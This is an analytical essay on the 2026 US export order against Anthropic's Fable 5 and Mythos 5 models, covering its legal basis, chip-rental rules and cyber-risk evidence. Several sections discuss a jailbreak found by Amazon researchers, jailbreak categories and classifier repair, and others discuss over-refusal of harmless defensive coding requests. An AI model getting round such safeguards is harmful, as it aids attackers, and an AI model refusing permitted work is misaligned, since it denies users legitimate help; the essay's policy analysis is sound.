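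Lutnick also announced the decision on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). By saying "approve", he went further than his letter, which withdrew a license requirement but did not certify the model as safe.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own app and API. Anthropic said it would restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report.

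### What Anthropic agreed to

The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report, quotes Lutnick's summary of the agreement. He said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the two models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for them and for future models, and report "any malicious activity" to it.

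Anthropic described its commitments in more detail the same day:

- For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, chosen government partners will get early access to the model and its safeguards. They can run their own tests before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
- Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the government. It will share new safeguards for testing, send officials its reports on threats before publishing them, and take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
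- Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic conceded because of the order. The company had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and said the list combined existing work with new proposals. The two versions also differ in places. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would report "any" malicious activity, while Anthropic promised to report jailbreaks and misuse patterns that it considers significant. An unknown user's failed attempt to get help with a minor hack might have to be reported under Lutnick's wording but not under Anthropic's.

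The difference matters because Commerce ended the letter by reserving the right to reconsider and to reimpose a license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes it. The law firm notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and guarantees Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. Commerce could also reimpose the requirement without accusing Anthropic of breaking its commitments, since a change in circumstances is enough.

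The clause may add little to Commerce's legal powers. If the department had the authority to send the first letter, it could presumably send another without having reserved the right. But the clause makes Anthropic's freedom to export the models depend on promises about how the company will behave, including with models it has not yet built.

### Access to Mythos 5 since July

Bove wrote on 1 July that both models were again available to their respective users, but Anthropic's announcement described a more limited return for Mythos 5. The company had restored access for a set of U.S. organizations and was still coordinating with the government to restore it for the other American and international members of Project Glasswing. The export order no longer barred the international members, but they had to wait for Anthropic and the government to decide on their access.

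Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 before the order, so ending the license requirement would not open it to the public. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that, from 21 August, business customers could use the model indirectly through Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes. Customers see the flaws and proposed fixes but cannot give Mythos 5 instructions, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic was working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way. It said it was still expanding direct access through Project Glasswing with the U.S. government, focusing on organizations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

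Relations with Commerce had improved by then. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 2 September, a reporter asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. Lutnick replied, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company had done what the administration asked, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

Anthropic has since released two successors, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, and limits both to vetted organizations. Security teams can apply through its Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through a similar program for the life sciences, according to the product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public can use Fable 5.2, which is again the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards.

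## Is letting a foreigner use a hosted model an export?

Under the law as BIS had applied it until June 2026, letting a foreigner use a hosted model was usually not an export. The user receives answers, not the model itself, and BIS had long said that using software on someone else's computer is not an export. The government has a better argument when an answer contains controlled technology, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not make it in the June 2026 order. He relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, and required a license for every foreign person in the world. To uphold the whole order, a court would have had to find that using a model counts as exporting it, and that at least one of those provisions allows a requirement that broad.

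### The military-intelligence provision

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific" exports, reexports or in-country transfers of any item subject to the EAR. BIS can do this only if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence end use or end user in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a country under a broader embargo, such as Iran or North Korea.

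BIS defines these users narrowly, as the intelligence or reconnaissance organizations of a country's armed forces or national guard. They include Russia's Main Intelligence Directorate (GRU) and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A separate section covers those countries' other intelligence agencies. A ransomware gang working only for itself would not count, no matter how much damage it could do with Fable 5.

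Lutnick still had some basis for seeing a risk. Mayer Brown wrote on Mondaq that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding "a factual basis in public record". Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials also worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

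Hoefer describes two ways to decide whether a risk is "unacceptable." Officials can ask whether a model lets an adversary do more than other tools already allow, or they can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defense, that other public models could find the same flaws, matters a great deal under the first approach but very little under the second. Section 744.22(b) does not require either approach, so Commerce had wide discretion.

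The worldwide scope is harder to justify. The regulation covers the listed countries' military-intelligence users "wherever located", and Commerce could argue that a provider cannot tell a GRU officer using a Canadian front company from an ordinary Canadian business. But if the chance that any foreigner might pass on access were enough, neither the list of countries nor the word "specific" would limit anything. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes Commerce's usual practice of writing to chip exporters about particular customers, often in China, that may be involved in weapons programs.

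The licensing procedure also fits poorly. An applicant under section 744.22 must describe everything it knows about the military-intelligence use. If Anthropic had applied for a license to serve a Canadian law firm that wanted help with contracts, it would have had no such use to describe, but BIS's stated policy would still have been to presume denial.

### The emerging-technology provision

Section 4817(b)(1) more clearly supports acting by letter. The U.S. Code allows the Commerce Secretary to impose "interim controls", such as informing a person that they need a license. The Code requires at least a license requirement for embargoed countries, but sets no maximum level of control. The Secretary must consider which countries already face restrictions and who might use the technology, but may still require a license worldwide.

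However, these controls apply only to technology the government has already identified through a process set out in subsection (a). That process must involve several agencies and include a period for public comment. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would hold back American developers, and whether controls would keep the technology from spreading. Commerce issued the order three days after Anthropic released the models, and the department has not publicly pointed to an earlier finding that covers them.

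Subsection (b) lets Commerce impose an interim control without first writing a regulation, but Commerce must still identify the technology. Commerce can reply that an interim control would be of little use if officials had to invite comments before responding to a danger they learned about the night before. That is a sensible practical argument, but the wording of the subsection does not support it.

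Congress also stated in ECRA that the United States should use export controls only after fully considering their economic effects and "only to the extent necessary" for national security or foreign policy (U.S. Code, 2021). It added that controls by one country alone are less effective when foreign sources widely offer the same item. These statements favor a narrower order, but they are probably too general for a court to strike down an order on that basis alone.

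### A prompt sent from Paris

Both provisions cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but neither defines using a model as one of them. Suppose an engineer in Paris asks Fable 5 to check her company's code for flaws. Her prompt goes to a server in Virginia, which runs the model and sends its answer back to Paris. The government might say Anthropic has exported any of four things.

**The weights** stay in Virginia. If Anthropic had copied them to a data center near Paris to give her faster answers, it would have exported them when it moved the files, not each time she typed a prompt.

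**Software.** The program that runs the model also stays on the server. Her browser or phone may download a small program that displays the chat. The National Law Review warns that a cloud company can become subject to the EAR by sending software to its customers, sometimes in the background. But if Anthropic exported the chat program, only that program would come under control, not the model.

ECRA defines **technology** to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". An ordinary answer about the engineer's code contains nothing that BIS controls, but a different answer might contain controlled technology.

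Hosted access is best described as a service, since Anthropic ran its model on its own computers for a customer. But ECRA defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, and does not list services.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, similarly writes that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology." The government's best textual reply is that ECRA defines an export broadly. The definition begins with the word "includes", so it may cover more than its examples, one of which is sending an item out of the country "in any manner". But even that reading requires Anthropic to have sent an item, and the engineer has received only an answer.

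### BIS's guidance on cloud computing

BIS had considered similar transactions before. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion on companies that rent out computing capacity, which customers use to store data or run programs. It concluded that this service is not subject to the EAR because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009).

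In November 2014, BIS answered a question closer to the Paris example, about online stores whose customers use an application, with all its features, without downloading it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer who summarized the opinions, thought this one completed BIS's guidance on how companies could serve customers abroad without needing export authorization. The guidance applies only if the provider does not export controlled software or technology along with the service.

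Commerce could argue that a frontier model is different. The 2009 question was about running "pre-determined programs" on data the customer supplied. A hosted payroll program, for example, returns a company's own figures in a new form. A frontier model may give the customer new information, which BIS had no reason to consider in 2009.

This difference is a good reason to look at what an answer contains, but not to treat every answer as an export of the model. If the engineer asks Fable 5 for a birthday poem, she learns no more about building it than a payroll customer learns about writing payroll software.

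### A foreign user inside the United States

If the same engineer is working in Chicago on a temporary visa, nothing leaves the country, so Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only if someone releases technology or source code to her. A Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. The engineer sees neither weights nor source code, and the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic has released the model to her.

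If that is right, Commerce had no authority over ordinary foreign users in the United States. If the order had not covered them, Anthropic could have complied by blocking connections from abroad, and might have kept Fable 5 running for people in the United States.

According to the essay, Commerce will probably answer that access can lead to release through distillation. Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of copying its models that way. The essay responds with an analogy to object code, which BIS excludes from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

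The analogy is persuasive for a single user, because one conversation gives a competitor almost nothing. Millions of conversations might be valuable, so Commerce could have a better case against customers who collect answers in bulk than against every user.

The order fits the deemed-export rule much better where it covers Anthropic's own foreign staff, because those who work directly with the weights can inspect the technology itself.

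### When an answer contains controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests avoiding most of these problems by treating certain answers as the export. Suppose BIS controls the production methods for a military-grade sensor, and Fable 5 gives the engineer in Paris detailed, unpublished instructions for making one. Anthropic has arguably sent controlled technology to France, just as if an employee had emailed it. BIS's cloud guidance would not help the company, because it does not cover providers that send technology to customers. Rozenshtein applies the same reasoning to answers that help someone build or use controlled tools for cyberattacks.

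Commerce would still have to connect the answer to a particular controlled item, and Lutnick's letter identified none. The test in the EAR is also whether information is "required" for an item, while ECRA uses the word "necessary". If the model only repeats what anyone can read in a public library, the information is already published and the EAR do not apply to it.

A sound case for restricting some of a model's answers does not justify requiring a license for all of them. Rozenshtein says the government would need to defend the total ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on how well the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

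I would not expect a court to accept this easily, because export law usually deals with such risks by punishing the release.

An American engineer can reveal controlled designs on a phone call to Germany, but she does not need a license for every call.

Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as saying the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Lutnick required a license to export, reexport or transfer the models. If using a chatbot is none of those things, Anthropic could answer the engineer in Paris without a license even if the letter was valid. But Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by acting on that reading.

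### Powers that Lutnick did not cite

ECRA also lets Commerce control the activities of U.S. persons, including American companies, when those activities relate to certain foreign bodies, even if nothing is exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) restricted support for foreign military intelligence under this power. Congress widened this power in December 2022 to cover "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services". The bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) then proposed rules to match the wider power.

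Under this power, Commerce could plausibly stop Anthropic from running a model for the GRU, even if only the model's answers left Virginia. Commerce could not use it to cut off a bakery in Paris, because the law refers to "specific" services. The power would therefore fit the danger Lutnick described better than the theory he used does, but it would not support a worldwide ban.

The Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But those sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so they do not show that Commerce can control cloud services under ECRA.

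### The free-speech objection

The emergency powers act also protects "informational materials" from control, under a provision called the Berman Amendment. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the order, argued that this protection applied. Harvard Law Review treats the protection as a limit that the EAR lack, but section 4817 of the U.S. Code contains a version of it. The Secretary may not use that section to control technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title, where the Berman Amendment appears.

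If a court decided that Fable 5 or its answers were informational materials, Lutnick could lose one of his two grounds, but he would still have section 744.22. The informational-materials argument is stronger for the answers, which are text that people read, than for the model, which can also write and test working attack code.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could invoke the exclusion for published software, because so many people used the models. That argument seems weak, since Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 but never published the weights. One could also argue that the Constitution bars the government from stopping people from exchanging lawful information just because a model wrote some of it. Developers of encryption software raised a related objection to export controls in the 1990s.

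### Questions from Congress

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. In the letter, which Liccardo's office published, they asked him to name every legal authority he relied on and to say whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process. They cited section 4817(b)(2)(B) for that process, but the requirement is in subsection (a)(2).

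They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, and asked whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers or would write a general rule. They offered to hear classified answers in private. Neither side appears to have published any written reply from Commerce. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later testified that the law did not require other agencies to review the letter, but that answers only part of what they asked.

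### Why no court decided

Courts have limited power to review decisions under ECRA. Section 4821 exempts those decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency for acting without enough evidence or skipping public comment. Challengers can still argue that an agency violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. They can also point out that section 4817 separately requires public comment.

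Legion's suit, to which Anthropic was not a party, could have tested these arguments. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims.

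No later case on the order has come to light, so Commerce's theory remains untested. Two other rulings involving Anthropic concern its separate dispute with the Pentagon and don't settle whether using a model is an export. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a California judge called the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk "unlawful retaliation". A divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon in a related case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

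### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to remote access in November, this time for chips. According to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS had since November 2023 required a license to export advanced chips to companies based in China, including their branches in other countries. But a Chinese company's branch in Malaysia could still rent time on a Malaysian data center's chips.

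BIS addressed this with a new section of the EAR, 744.24, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a license if it knows that chips or servers will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another country under a U.S. arms embargo, or Macau. The threshold is more than 12 million aggregate Total Processing Performance (TPP).

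TPP measures how much a chip can do:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits used in each operation

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. WilmerHale calls it low, noting that the AI Diffusion Rule treated more than twice that amount as a small order that companies could export without a license.

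BIS adds up the computing power that all the covered customers receive. Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 500 H100s to one Chinese-owned company, which comes to about 7.9 million TPP. If it then rents 400 more to a second, the total rises to about 14.3 million and the data center needs a license. It needs one even if it bought the chips years earlier for other customers, because BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among sites that function as a single system.

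The requirement applies to whoever exports, holds or is responsible for the hardware, including American companies that run data centers abroad. If a data center's operator will not give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Operators that already serve covered customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to get a license. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

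The table compares the rule with the June order.

| | June 2026 order | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled items | Two named models | Advanced chips and servers, with related software and technology |
| Customers covered | Every foreign person | Companies based in China, Macau or arms-embargoed countries, or owned by companies based there |
| Minimum amount | None | More than 12 million aggregate TPP |
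| Who needs a license | Anthropic | Exporters and holders of the hardware |
| Form | Private letter | Published rule, with comments due by 19 January 2027 |

BIS has a better legal argument for controlling the use of chips in foreign data centers, because those chips left the United States. A change of end use within a foreign country counts as an in-country transfer, and a data center that starts using its chips for a Chinese company has arguably made such a change. No similar argument works for a model whose weights have stayed in the United States.

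The argument can still be challenged because the chips have not moved and the data center operator still owns and runs them. WilmerHale sees the rule as a significant exception to BIS's cloud guidance and says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose all of it.

The rule can also affect hosted models. WilmerHale says data centers may have to ask whether a permitted customer is using their machines to train or provide models for a Chinese company. A developer that rents chips in Malaysia to serve Chinese customers could therefore put the data center over the threshold. Section 744.24 would not apply if the developer served the same customers from chips that had never left Virginia, because nobody would have exported them.

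### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, Commerce could require licenses when it finds that remote use of covered equipment could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

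Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this authority. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, says the bill reflects a judgment that BIS needs more power to regulate remote access. A pending bill is usually weak evidence of what existing law means, since Congress may only want to remove doubt. This bill is stronger evidence because BIS itself had urged Congress to pass it, as WilmerHale notes.

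The bill had not become law as of mid-November, according to WilmerHale. Lawmakers have since focused on attaching three other measures to the annual defense bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had cleared all three for the final package, and did not list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

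Some of the Remote Access Security Act's purpose may survive in the AI Overwatch Act. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added provisions to the latter bill on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centers. Because those provisions concern chips, they would not settle whether Anthropic may answer a prompt from a user in Paris. If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

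## Did the June 2026 order reduce the risk, and what did it cost?

Judging by the public evidence, the June 2026 order probably did little to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. Cutting an adversary off from a model lowers risk only if the model can do something that the adversary's other available models can't, and only until one of them can do the same. Suppose a foreign spy agency is looking for flaws in a bank's software. If Fable 5 finds the same ten flaws as a model the agency can download, cutting off Fable 5 doesn't protect the bank. If Fable 5 also finds an eleventh, the cut-off helps until a downloadable model finds that flaw or the bank fixes it.

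The agency would also have to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The order's benefit therefore depended on what an attacker could have gained by bypassing them, and on how soon the attacker could have gotten the same thing elsewhere.

### What the bypass produced

Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The inference is fair, but the danger depends on what the researchers got the model to do.

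Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and tested whether other models could do the same things. It said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the day of the order, Anthropic had described the flaws it had seen as minor, relatively simple and already known.

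Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale. It named the models in its post but did not report how many attempts each one needed or how much help the testers gave. A model that finds a flaw on its first attempt is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in fifty attempts.

The best outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She once helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking software, and she sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

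Moussouris concluded that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work, and that trying to block such work would weaken the model for defenders. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She later wrote that other frontier models would find the same bugs.

More than 80 security executives and experts, including Moussouris, made a similar argument in an open letter to the Commerce Secretary. They called models of this class "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the reported results. If Moussouris was right that no other outside expert had read the report, the other signatories relied mostly on her account and their own experience with the models. Their letter is therefore better evidence about what AI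 models could generally do in June than about this bypass. Commerce gave no technical evidence for the opposite view in its letter.

### Whether Mythos-level abilities were at risk

Anthropic's comparison does not show that the models are equally capable, because a weaker model can match a stronger one on an easy task. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger was that someone would find a better bypass and reach the model's full abilities.

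Government test results partly support the official. In July, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department group that tests AI models, published scores for several models, including Mythos Preview, the April predecessor of Mythos 5. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent. But on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 percent and Mythos Preview scored 65.6 percent.

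CAISI ran these tests with the companies' outer filters switched off, so the scores show what an attacker could gain by completely bypassing either company's safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported in May that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tested GPT-5.5 and concluded that recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and may have had a larger lead. Still, if officials feared the capabilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, they had some reason to worry about those behind GPT-5.5's too, but they took no action against GPT-5.5.

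An attacker would probably need a universal jailbreak to reach those abilities through Fable 5. Anthropic uses that term for a jailbreak that unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous task, and a minor one unblocks only tasks that are probably harmless but that the safeguards refuse as a precaution. Anthropic classifies Amazon's bypass as minor. According to Anthropic, the U.S. government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards before the launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

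However, Anthropic expected someone to find a universal bypass eventually, and it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attacks. The disagreement is therefore about whether a minor bypass in the first week made a universal one more likely. The minor bypass seems weak evidence of that, because Amazon's researchers got through a part of the safeguards that Anthropic had deliberately set to refuse harmless work, and their result shows little about the parts that guard against serious attacks.

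The order would have done more good if a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos itself, as a single-source report claimed, because such a group would not have needed a bypass. But Anthropic could have ended that access by closing the accounts involved, without cutting off anyone else.

### How Anthropic repaired the safeguards

Working closely with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. As with the earlier classifiers, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Anthropic said the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

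The figure covers only that technique, and someone might find a different one or change this one enough that the classifier misses it. News reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attribute the figure to Anthropic and cite no independent measurement. Anthropic said that CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had considered inadequate on 12 June.

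A 99 percent success rate is also less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent

Real attempts are not independent, because a method that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Anthropic may also notice the repeated attempts and close the account. But the example shows why a company needs monitoring as well as a filter.

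Another problem with the repair is that Anthropic sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same exploit in Anthropic's own tests. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the repair made attackers' work only slightly harder. The repair did more good if the comparison is wrong and Fable 5 gave users help that other models couldn't, but then the government's original concern was also more justified.

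### The harmless requests that the repair blocks

Most people who ask an AI model about software flaws want to fix them, but a filter cannot easily distinguish these people from attackers. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It had already made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. CyberScoop reported that security workers joked on launch day about the basic defensive tasks Fable 5 refused.

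Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It did not publish a rate, but even a low one can affect many people. Suppose users send 10 million coding requests and 1,000 of them are attacks. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other requests will stop 990 attacks and about 100,000 harmless requests, so about 99 percent of the requests it stops will be harmless.

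These people usually get a weaker answer from Opus 4.8 rather than no answer. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some users complained within days that the returned model was worse and restricted coding and basic biology questions more. Anthropic said it would spend the following weeks improving the filter. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the repair hurts the organizations that most need help, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5.

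### How long a cut-off could matter

Even if Fable 5 had given attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, cutting off access would only have delayed them. Developers of open-weight models eventually match the abilities of closed ones, and nobody can cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded.

Evaluators estimate the delay by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, with older American models. On 70 short tests of particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through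 most of 2025.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI combines the results of many tests into one score, on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model scoring 400 points higher should solve it about 91 percent of the time.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. So while Fable 5 was offline for everyone, an attacker could download a model about as good at many hacking tasks as the best American models of February. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model.

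Officials could have considered a similar estimate before they acted. On 4 June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a senior UK AISI official's view that open models might be only five to seven months behind frontier models.

A rough estimate of how long a cut-off could matter is:

Useful life of a cut-off ≈ open-weight lag − time since the ability first appeared

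The table applies this to the order, using UK AISI's range of four to seven months.

| What an adversary might have gained | When the ability appeared | How long a cut-off from 12 June could matter |
|---|---|---|
| The results in Amazon's report | Already present in Kimi K2.7 and other models, according to Anthropic | No time at all |
| The abilities of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About two to five months |
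| Abilities new in Mythos 5 | June 2026 | About four to seven months |

The order lasted 18 days, less than a third of the shortest period in the last two rows. After that, any protection came from Anthropic's safeguards and its vetting of Mythos 5 users.

The delay for Mythos-level abilities may be longer. UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In late July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model whose weights Moonshot had promised to publish that month. The evaluators again switched off the American models' outer filters. The table combines figures from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

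| Test | Leading U.S. models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

More than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 still trailed well behind it. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, but the simulated network had no defenders. These results make the government's concern about Mythos-level abilities more reasonable, because an adversary could not have got those abilities from an open model that summer instead of from Fable 5.

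### Whether access to Fable 5 helps rivals catch up

The lag may depend on who can use the best closed models. Michael Kratsios, the U.S. president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. If he was right, cutting off foreign users could slow competitors as well as attackers.

The public could use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, which left little time for distillation. The Decoder notes that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on hacking, since Anthropic's classifiers block most answers about cyberattacks. If so, the safeguards also kept the most dangerous abilities from being copied. Moussouris thought the order had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them, because they could keep using GPT-5.5 and other models.

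### Why the cyber estimate does not apply to other fields

UK AISI tested only hacking abilities and said its results support no conclusions about others. In CAISI's tests, the lag varied by ability even for one model. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on hacking but six months behind overall, where it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It scored 91.4 percent on graduate-level science questions, close to Mythos Preview's 92.9 percent, but its ExploitBench score was less than half of Mythos Preview's.

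The gap between skills is even clearer in Kimi K3, which ranked above Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, according to the National Law Review, but was far behind the leading American models on hacking. Such gaps can appear because a developer has more training data for one skill than another, or because some tests are too easy to separate good models from excellent ones. A government would therefore need separate measurements to know how long a restriction would matter for biological risk.

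### Whether the halt bought time

The administration has defended the order as a precaution. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the aim was to prevent cyberattacks on vital infrastructure in the United States and allied countries (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). He also said the administration had worked out how to release the technology without endangering infrastructure or the financial sector.

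A better argument for the order rests on its timing. On 12 June nobody had finished checking Amazon's report, and several companies had raised concerns with officials. If the report had turned out to describe a serious bypass, attackers could have used it for as long as Fable 5 stayed online. Turning the model off prevented that while Anthropic trained the new classifier. It also gave the government a strong position in the talks, which ended with Anthropic's promises on testing and sharing information.

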